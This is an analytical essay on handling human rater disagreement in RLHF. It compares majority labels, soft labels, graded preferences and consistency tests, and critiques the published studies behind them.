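### Written rules instead of votes

A deployed assistant has to respond even when people disagree. The case for a written rule is strong when requests are dangerous. Users and critics can read a rule and object to it, while a preference learned by a reward model is hard to find. A rule also gives the same result however often someone asks, and it can protect people who have no say in the ratings, such as someone a user wants to harm.

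*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends specific guidelines and labels tied to individual rules where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Raters can judge whether a reply follows a rule more easily than whether it is good. Zhang and colleagues don't oppose this approach. They criticise AI judges partly for penalising assistants that follow a consistent policy, such as refusing whenever any user thinks the assistant should.

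Rules suit some causes of disagreement better than others. An assistant can reasonably treat everyone who asks how to discipline a pet the same way, but no rule can set the right length of a reply about necklaces for every reader. The assistant can adapt the length of its replies to the user, and it can ask what an unclear request means. Because length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, much of the disagreement may not need to be resolved the same way for everyone.

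A written rule also changes what agreement measures. If a company tells raters to prefer responses that refuse a certain kind of request, nearly all of them may do so, including those who think the rule is wrong. Their agreement shows that the rule is clear. To find out whether people accept it, the company would have to ask them separately, without telling them how to answer.

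## Training on every vote instead of the majority label

When raters disagree, a developer who trains on their votes instead of settling the matter with a written rule can record the majority label, train on every vote as a separate example, or record the vote share as a soft label. The last two options keep the disagreement in the data, which makes the reward model less confident but doesn't guarantee a better policy.

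### Ten raters who split seven to three

Suppose ten raters compare two outputs and seven choose A. Let d be A's lead over B in score. The majority label treats the pair as though all ten raters had chosen A. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is

L(d) = −0.7 · log σ(d) − 0.3 · log σ(−d)

This is lowest at a predicted preference of 70%, which means a lead of about 0.85.

Training on the ten votes separately adds up seven copies of −log σ(d) and three of −log σ(−d). The total is 10 · L(d), which is minimized at the same d as L(d). The factor of ten matters only when pairs have different numbers of votes. Separate votes then give a pair with ten votes ten times the weight of a pair with one, while soft labels weight them equally. The heavier weight usually makes sense because ten votes are better evidence than one.

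A single vote per pair also preserves the split between raters, on average. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that all labelling schemes whose labels average to the true vote share have the same expected loss. Single votes like those in OpenAI's 2020 dataset meet this condition, because if 70% of raters prefer A, a randomly chosen rater picks A 70% of the time.

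The majority label exaggerates how strongly people favor the more popular response. If 70% of people prefer A, a majority of three raters picks A 78% of the time, and a majority of nine picks A 90% of the time. Over many such pairs, A's fitted reward lead grows from 0.85 with one rater to 1.29 with three and 2.21 with nine, even though the share of people who prefer A is still 70%. The choice of label therefore matters mainly when a developer collects several votes per pair and discards the minority votes.

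*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that training classifiers on the majority label from three annotators caused this kind of overconfidence on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. The paper suggests that reward models have the same problem, but does not test this hypothesis.

### Five ways to handle disagreement about toxicity

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared several of these choices using ratings from 1,095 people, nearly all from the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and gender stereotyping, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three people rating each response. All the prompts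 concerned gender. An uncensored model wrote the responses and was sometimes given instructions, such as to answer like someone who believes in patriarchy.

Because people rated one response at a time, the researchers built preference pairs by treating the higher-rated response as the winner. They then used DPO, which doesn't involve a separate reward model, to train seven uncensored open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' outputs from 0 to 1. In a check on 50 responses, its scores agreed with two human experts 85% of the time.

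The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the untrained models. The paper doesn't give the training set sizes, so the middle column is calculated from its other figures. That column counts toxicity labels before the researchers turned them into pairs.

| Ratings used for training | Toxicity labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
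| Majority rating for each response | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One random rating for each response | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Training on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than training on the majority rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

The confidence intervals for these results appear only in charts, but the p-values reported for other comparisons imply standard errors of roughly 0.02 to 0.04. With errors of that size, the advantage of training on every rating over training on the majority rating (0.084) is probably real, but it could be as small as 0.01 or as large as 0.16. The difference between training on every rating and training on the average (0.013) is too small to distinguish from chance.

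### More examples or more disagreement?

The set with every rating has about three times as many labels as the majority set, so its advantage could come from having more training examples. But the averaged set has the same number of labels as the majority set and still achieved 85% of the advantage. Having more examples therefore can't explain most of the result, although two sets with equal numbers of labels may still yield different numbers of preference pairs.

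But averaging also loses disagreement. Three ratings of "neutral" have the same average as one each of "strongly disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", so the training data no longer shows which responses divided the raters. The average does still include information from all three raters about how toxic a response is.

The majority rating often loses that information. With three raters and five possible answers, all three may choose differently. The researchers broke these ties at random, and did the same when a response had only two ratings and they differed. In those cases the majority rating is one person's rating, which would explain why it did little better than one random rating. Ties would be much rarer with ten raters choosing between two outputs, so the 53% figure is weak evidence about majority votes in ordinary preference data.

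Comparing every rating with one random rating does measure the value of more ratings, since neither set favours the majority. Tripling the ratings increased the reduction in toxicity from 0.146 to 0.242, but also tripled the cost. Spending the same money on one rating each for 5,475 different responses might have worked as well or better, but the researchers didn't test this.

The poor result for unanimous ratings is even harder to interpret. Raters gave different scores to about 85% of responses, so requiring unanimity discards most of the dataset. Google's experiment with summaries avoided this problem by using training sets of equal size.

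Models trained only on ratings of *emotional awareness* also became less toxic, by about 0.146, the same as models trained on one random toxicity rating per response. Much of the improvement therefore didn't require toxicity labels. Any sensible ratings may be enough to remove the most hostile responses from these uncensored models, and how researchers combine the ratings may affect only the rest of the improvement.

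### Who rated, and on what scale

Ali and colleagues also trained models on ratings from different groups, with equal numbers from each. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035 (p = 0.002). Models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', by 0.049 (p = 0.010), and models trained on White participants' ratings scored higher than those trained on Black participants', by 0.046 (p = 0.001).

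These differences partly result from how the groups used the scale. Men's odds of rating a response as toxic were 18% lower than women's, which the paper describes as men rating responses 18% less toxic. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of men would. Conservative and Black participants were more likely than liberal and White participants to find a response emotionally aware.

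GPT-4o-mini, rather than the participants, judged all the trained models, so the results don't show that one group's ratings made better models by everyone's standards. A model trained on conservatives' ratings might score higher if conservatives judged its emotional awareness. The comparison of majority and average ratings has the same limitation.

Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with yes-or-no ratings. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging answers, and dropped "neutral" from the yes-or-no version. Merging creates more ties between responses, which can leave fewer pairs with a clear winner, so the number of examples may also explain some of this difference. The paper reports almost identical p-values for five points against three (0.0140) and five points against two (0.0141), although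 the second difference is more than twice as large, so one of them is probably a misprint.

Finally, the researchers compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several outputs for the same prompt. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. GRPO learns from text that the model writes during training, whereas the participants had rated a fixed set of responses. The gap may therefore be due as much to how well the ratings carried over to new text as to the choice of algorithm.

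### Soft labels from an AI rater

Collecting enough votes for reliable soft labels is expensive, so some researchers take the vote shares from a language model instead. For *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-L which of two outputs was better and used the probability it assigned to each answer as the vote share. PaLM 2-L assigned nearly all the probability to one output in most pairs from the standard datasets, so the researchers also created closer pairs by matching the preferred outputs against new ones from PaLM 2-L.

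They trained a smaller PaLM 2 model in three ways. Ordinary DPO used only the winner. A second method used the vote share p as a target, as in the seven-to-three example. A third, called geometric averaging, used the vote share as a weight, with the loss

−log σ((2p − 1) · d)

where d is now the lead that DPO infers from the policy's own probabilities. For a 70% share, the loss multiplies d by 0.4, and for an even split it multiplies d by 0, so the pair has no effect. Unlike the soft target, this loss never tells the policy to stop at a particular lead. It only makes the policy learn more slowly from close pairs.

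The table shows how often each policy's outputs beat those of PaLM 2-L.

| Training method | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | Everyday plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 16.9% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Vote share as target | 17.2% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Vote share as weight | 19.3% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 85.5% |

Training on the vote share was no better than training on the winner alone on three of the four tasks, and it was clearly worse on everyday plans. Yet it was the best method on average at predicting which of two plans the AI rater preferred. Ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on familiar kinds of pairs to 62% on pairs that included plans by GPT-4.

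The researchers say this happens because a policy that closely matches the vote shares also stays close to the common outputs in its training data, even when better ones are available. Training towards a 70% share stops pushing the policy towards the winner once it reaches that target, but the judge rewards it for going further. A smaller β might recover part of the loss.

PaLM 2-L served as both rater and judge, so the results show which method PaLM 2-L scores highest and may not carry over to people. The win rates also count a narrow win as a full one. When the researchers averaged the judge's confidence instead, the scores on everyday plans were much closer, at 63.9% for the winner alone, 60.3% for the target and 64.8% for the weight.

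### Letting raters say "slightly better"

A rater can also give a graded answer, which takes one judgement instead of ten. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Meta collected four levels of preference strength for Llama 3 but trained on only the two strongest, which it treated as the same. They propose keeping all the levels and giving each one a number. Under their suggested instructions, raters choose "slightly better" when they think 75% of people would prefer that response.

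To test this, they treated the scores of a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, calculated the preference share for each pair, and simulated raters who answered on scales with different numbers of levels. They then trained two small reward models on each kind of label, with five runs each. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of test pairs from outside the training data.

| Simulated labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
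|---|---|---|
| Exact preference share | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Adding a tie to the two-level scale raised accuracy by more than three points, and a five-level scale was almost as accurate as the exact share of votes. On pairs like the training data, however, accuracy was 93% to 94% with all the labels.

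The simulated raters were more consistent than real people. If 70% of people preferred A, 60% of the three-level labels would be ties, 40% would favour A, and none would favour B. These labels average 0.7, just as two-level votes do, but their variance is 0.06 instead of 0.21, so one graded answer is worth three or four ordinary votes. This advantage would shrink with real raters, because the 30% who preferred B would sometimes say so.

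Liu, Pan and colleagues also varied the share of tied pairs in a training set of fixed size. Reward models trained on sets with 25% to 75% ties did about as well as one trained on a set with no ties, but those trained only on ties did no better than guessing. Gooding and Mansoor found a similar pattern with low-agreement pairs.

### How to spend a rating budget

Ten thousand votes can cover 10,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs ten times. For reward training, covering more pairs usually looks better, as it did for OpenAI in 2020, because the reward model trains on ten times as many outputs. A developer who already has ten votes on a pair should use all of them, but this doesn't justify buying that many.

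Evaluation is different because the evaluator may need to know how people divide on each item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research presented at a 2026 conference, examines this trade-off in model testing. It doesn't train any reward models.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes how researchers built a simulator from five datasets of human ratings on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. The simulator generated ratings for two models, one worse than the other by a known amount. The researchers tested thousands of ways to split a budget between items and raters to see which would reliably detect the worse model.

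Many items with a few raters each worked best for checking whether a model matches the majority label, while fewer items with more raters worked better for comparing whole distributions of answers. Total variation, one measure of the difference between distributions, is 0.3 between a 7–3 split and a unanimous vote for the same majority label. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per item, but about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

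Other studies favour spreading the votes:

- *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating every document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice.
- *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied how well a few votes predict the rest of a panel's. On one emotion dataset, the first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction error (log loss) by 0.583 and the second by only 0.221. Spreading a fixed budget over more items was better in all 15 simulated settings, and significantly so in 14.

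But a follow-up to the Google study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), again found that more responses per item were an efficient way to detect differences between models. It also found that accounting for differences between raters increased the total budget needed.

A developer can collect one vote each for most training pairs and ten or more for each pair in a small test set. The developer can then use the test set to check whether the reward model predicts a 70% preference when 70% of people hold it.

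### What one averaged reward can't represent

Seven votes for A and three for B produce the same soft label whether seven raters would always choose A and three would always choose B, or all ten mildly prefer A and sometimes change their minds. Even if a reward model predicts a range of scores, training the policy reduces that range to one number.

The policy doesn't reproduce the vote share either, except in a special case. If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, the optimal policy writes A 70% of the time when β = 1, but almost always when β = 0.1. Keeping every vote prevents the reward from overstating the majority's preference, but it doesn't guarantee the minority a proportional share of the outputs.

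Graded answers can help when the groups differ in how much they care. If the seven say A is only slightly better, scored as 0.75, and the three say B is much better, scored as 0, the average is 0.525, and A's lead falls from 0.85 to 0.10. A strongly held minority view then counts for more, but there is still one ranking for everyone.

Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians that shows how an average can hide opposite majorities in different groups. Overall, 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. If raters split the same way over two replies on this subject, a single reward model would score the replies almost equally and predict a nearly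 even split in both groups.

More votes can't correct this, because the reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the reply. It would also need information about the rater, and the policy would need information about the user. Even then, group labels may explain only part of the disagreement. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with any number of raters. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, so separate rewards for men and women, or for liberals and conservatives, would still average over people who disagree a great deal.

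## Raters who disagree with themselves

Training a separate reward for each group of raters, or for each person, only makes sense if people have stable preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers rarely check whether they do. RLHF relies on three assumptions: that a rater has a preference between two outputs, that the rating task captures it, and that combining many people's answers recovers a signal. Researchers who study disagreement mostly question the third, but Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. They argue that developers should test these before deciding whether to average votes, keep vote shares or train separate rewards. The simplest test is to ask the same person the same question again.

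### Four kinds of answer

The argument draws on older research about surveys and decisions. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Paul Slovic argued in a 1995 paper on the construction of preference that people often work out a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. The form of the question can then change the answer. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down.

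Ghafouri and colleagues add two more kinds of answer. A measurement artefact comes from the rating task, for example when a rater misunderstands the scale. A genuine preference stays mostly the same over time and across wordings, although it may not be fully settled. The table shows their examples from PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies. In each row, one rater scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once.

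| Kind of answer | What the rater judged | Scores out of 100 | Cases | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 | Ask a better question |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
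| Genuine but unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The researchers sorted these 44 cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and they take this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But content type was one of their sorting criteria, so much of this pattern results from how they sorted the cases. Only four cases involved contested values, the judgements that worry the researchers most.

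Context might also explain the differences in scores, since a greeting might deserve 100 at the start of a conversation and 10 in the middle. Ghafouri and colleagues examined only cases where the scores were at least 15 points apart, so they can't say how often raters gave an identical reply nearly the same score. They acknowledge this, and also that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical.

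Non-attitudes may do little harm. If nobody cares which of two greetings is better and everyone guesses, the greetings correctly end up with the same score. Guessing does more damage when other raters have real opinions, because the guesses then act like randomly flipped labels. Artefacts can be worse, because a misleading instruction may push many raters in the same direction.

### Asking the same question twice

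Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the two replies, or compare answers to different questions about the same value. The first test measures the share of questions that a rater answers the same way both times.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 51 times (68%). They did so in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called it "much better" and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better".

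With so few comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some of the 24 changes may not have been reversals.

Even an exact self-agreement rate of 68% would be as ambiguous as an agreement rate between raters. Raters might have a favourite in every pair but choose it only 80% of the time, which is closer to Slovic's account, or they might have firm preferences on 36% of pairs and guess on the other 64%, which is closer to Converse's. Asking the same raters a third time wouldn't distinguish these cases, just as adding a third rater wouldn't. Asking a fourth time would barely help, since all four answers would match 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second.

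Repeated questions are more informative when developers compare them with agreement between raters. Let m be a rater's chance of choosing output A minus the same rater's chance of choosing B. If the answers are independent, one rater's two answers match with probability (1 + m²)/2, and two raters' answers match with probability (1 + m₁m₂)/2. Averaging over raters and pairs gives

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = ½ × (variance of m between raters)

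This calculation, which isn't from the paper, separates raters changing their own answers from lasting differences between raters. The raters in OpenAI's 2020 project agreed with each other 72% of the time. If they had also agreed with themselves only 72% of the time, there would have been no lasting differences for separate rewards to capture. Changed answers would have explained only 5 of the 28 points of disagreement if the raters had agreed with themselves 95% of the time.

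When raters judge the same pair twice, the delay has to be long enough for them to forget their first answers, or self-agreement will look too high. A rater who always picks the reply on the left will also look perfectly consistent unless the order is reversed, in which case they will contradict every earlier choice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore reverses the order when it repeats a pair after a delay, and includes pairs of identical replies to check whether raters notice.

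Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a basic version of the test, repeating 5% of the questions in a $5,000 project, would add $250. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to judge individuals. With 20 repeats, the estimate for someone who agrees with themselves 80% of the time has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Pooling all the raters gives a much more precise estimate for the dataset.

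*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when someone changes their answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and explained some of their choices. For four of each person's pairs, the page asking for an explanation presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Raters objected in only 18 of these 200 cases.

Wu takes this as evidence that the rating process shapes people's preferences. However, 69 of the explanations described the reply the person first chose, and 42 described the swapped one. Many people apparently had a reason for their first choice and didn't notice, or didn't mention, that the page showed the wrong reply. The experiment shows that raters are poor at catching swapped answers, but they might still have made the same choices if asked again.

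### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues take their broader evidence from two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 people and gave them no guidelines on what makes a good response. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful they found each of 150 prompts.

PluriHarms never repeats a prompt, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar ones. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how closely the lists matched, on a scale where identical prompts have a similarity of 1. They counted prompts as similar if they reached at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, and called a rater inconsistent on a similar pair if the rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs,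 and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%.

These percentages greatly overstate how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, people rated replies, but the researchers matched the ratings by prompt, so many inconsistent pairs came from raters who properly gave different scores to different replies. The researchers closely examined 136 inconsistent pairs and found that 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies, and only 44 also came from the same model.

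The median seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, which probably has the same problem. In this analysis, 54.0% of pairs were inconsistent with a similarity threshold of 0.6, and 54.8% were inconsistent when the prompts had to match exactly. If raters were contradicting themselves about similar content, we would expect this share to fall as the content became more alike.

In PluriHarms, similar prompts can differ in harm by design. Li and colleagues used a language model to write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and then selected the final 150. Only seven pairs were similar enough for the analysis, and 240 of their 673 comparisons were inconsistent.

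Ghafouri and colleagues decided that four of the seven pairs differed in meaning, and predicted which prompt in each should seem more harmful. For example, they expected a request for a more graphic story about animal cruelty to get the higher score. Their tables imply that in 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater gave a higher score to the prompt they had predicted. In other words, 44% of the supposed inconsistencies were reasonable judgements by the researchers' own standard. (The paper defines these categories differently in its main text and appendix, but only the appendix version fits the average scores.)

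The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent.

| What both prompts ask about | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2, 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2, 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6, 64.7 | 24% |

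The app prompts are the clearest evidence of unstable judgements, because individual scores moved far in both directions while the averages stayed almost the same. On the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points, so raters tended to find one version worse, and some may have seen a real difference because that version mentions ignoring alarms. The questions about executives are plainly harmless, so the 5% there were probably slips. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't easily explain their results, because the dataset excludes people who failed attention checks, but it may explain some of them.

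Across these three pairs, 29% of the comparisons differed by more than 15 points. That is a problem for anyone training on individual harm scores, but the 29% figure comes from only three pairs, which a single researcher judged equivalent.

It also doesn't show how often people would reverse a choice between two replies. Suppose a rater scores two replies 80 and 40 on Monday, then 60 and 20 on Friday. Both scores fell by 20 points, but the rater still prefers the same reply. Ratings and choices don't always match, either. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), the argument with the higher individual rating won the direct comparison in 75% of pairs, and in 84% when the ratings were far apart.

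A fixed threshold of 15 points is also more likely to count people who use the whole scale as inconsistent. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of ratings at the top or bottom of a five-point scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. When Ghafouri and colleagues instead required a difference of twice each rater's usual spread, the share of inconsistent pairs fell to 21% in PRISM and 15% in PluriHarms. Both figures use a looser similarity threshold of 0.6.

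### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100. Both effects appear smaller in the detailed results.

The 13.2 points is the difference between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the two groups are the same size, the overall average lies midway between them, so removing one group shifts it by about 6.6 points.

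The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only the consistent half of the raters changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure seems to add the two results together, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing half the raters at random would probably change some borderline labels too, but the paper doesn't report how many.

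The filter doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Language models first sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, the researchers then calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from random sets of the rater's scores

A thoughtful rater can easily have an inconsistency of 1, yet the filter removes raters with values near 1 on the assumption that their preferences are weak or absent. Suppose half the prompts in every theme are mild and half are severe. One rater gives 90 to everything about violence and 20 to everything about privacy, and has an inconsistency of 0. Another gives 20 to every mild prompt and 90 to every severe one, whatever the theme, and has an inconsistency of 1. Both might give exactly the same scores if asked again, but the filter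 would remove the second rater, who pays more attention to how harmful each request is.

More inconsistent raters also tended to give lower harm scores (correlation −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable, permissive judgements are distorting the average. However, the filter may simply be removing people with a more permissive view. The study has no independent standard of harm, so it can't show which label was right when the filter changes one.

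Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't remove one social group much more than another. But people within the same group can hold different views about harm, and the filter could remove one of those views.

Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one. They also acknowledge that RLHF works well in practice, which anyone who claims that invalid data is widespread has to explain. The errors may be harmless in ordinary use, or the people who evaluate the models may make the same errors as the people who trained them.

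### Consistent answers to the wrong question

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Consistency tests check reliability but not validity, so raters can pass all of them and still produce misleading labels.

Suppose ten raters have to choose the more accurate answer in each of several pairs of medical answers. Checking the facts takes too long, so they always pick the longer answer. A week later, they see the same pairs in the opposite order and make the same choices. They agree with each other and with themselves 100% of the time, even if the shorter answer is more accurate in 40% of pairs. A reward model could predict their choices perfectly and would teach the policy to write long answers. In a milder real example, OpenAI's raters in 2019 rewarded copying.

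Paying raters for consistency could encourage them to follow a simple rule instead of judging each pair. *How Humans Help LLMs* suggests showing raters the same pair twice and basing their contracts on how often their answers match. This would discourage random clicking, but a rater who always picked the longer response would also match every time. Including some questions with known answers would help catch raters who use such rules.

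In a second made-up case, three raters have to choose the more *helpful* reply to someone who has just lost their job. One reply explains how to claim benefits, and the other offers comfort. Two raters take "helpful" to mean informative and always choose the first kind of reply. The third takes it to mean supportive and always chooses the second. Each rater is consistent, so repeating questions will not reveal that they interpret "helpful" differently.

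All three raters might agree about which reply is more informative, which is more comforting and which this person needs, and disagree only about what the question means. If the developer records the majority label, the reward model learns that information is always better than comfort. If the developer keeps the disagreement, it may look like a lasting difference in taste that calls for separate rewards. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise that consistency tests can't detect this kind of disagreement, and recommend interviewing raters or analysing whether groups interpret the same question differently.

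Asking about each quality separately could also help. In *DMoERM* (2024), three annotators compared pairs of creative texts and agreed more often about specific qualities, such as readability and logic, than about which text was better overall. Judging those qualities first also increased their agreement on the overall choice. But a checklist can raise agreement just by getting everyone to use the same definition of "better". If the checklist leaves out comfort, the raters may agree that the reply about benefits is better, even when the person who lost their job would have preferred the other one.
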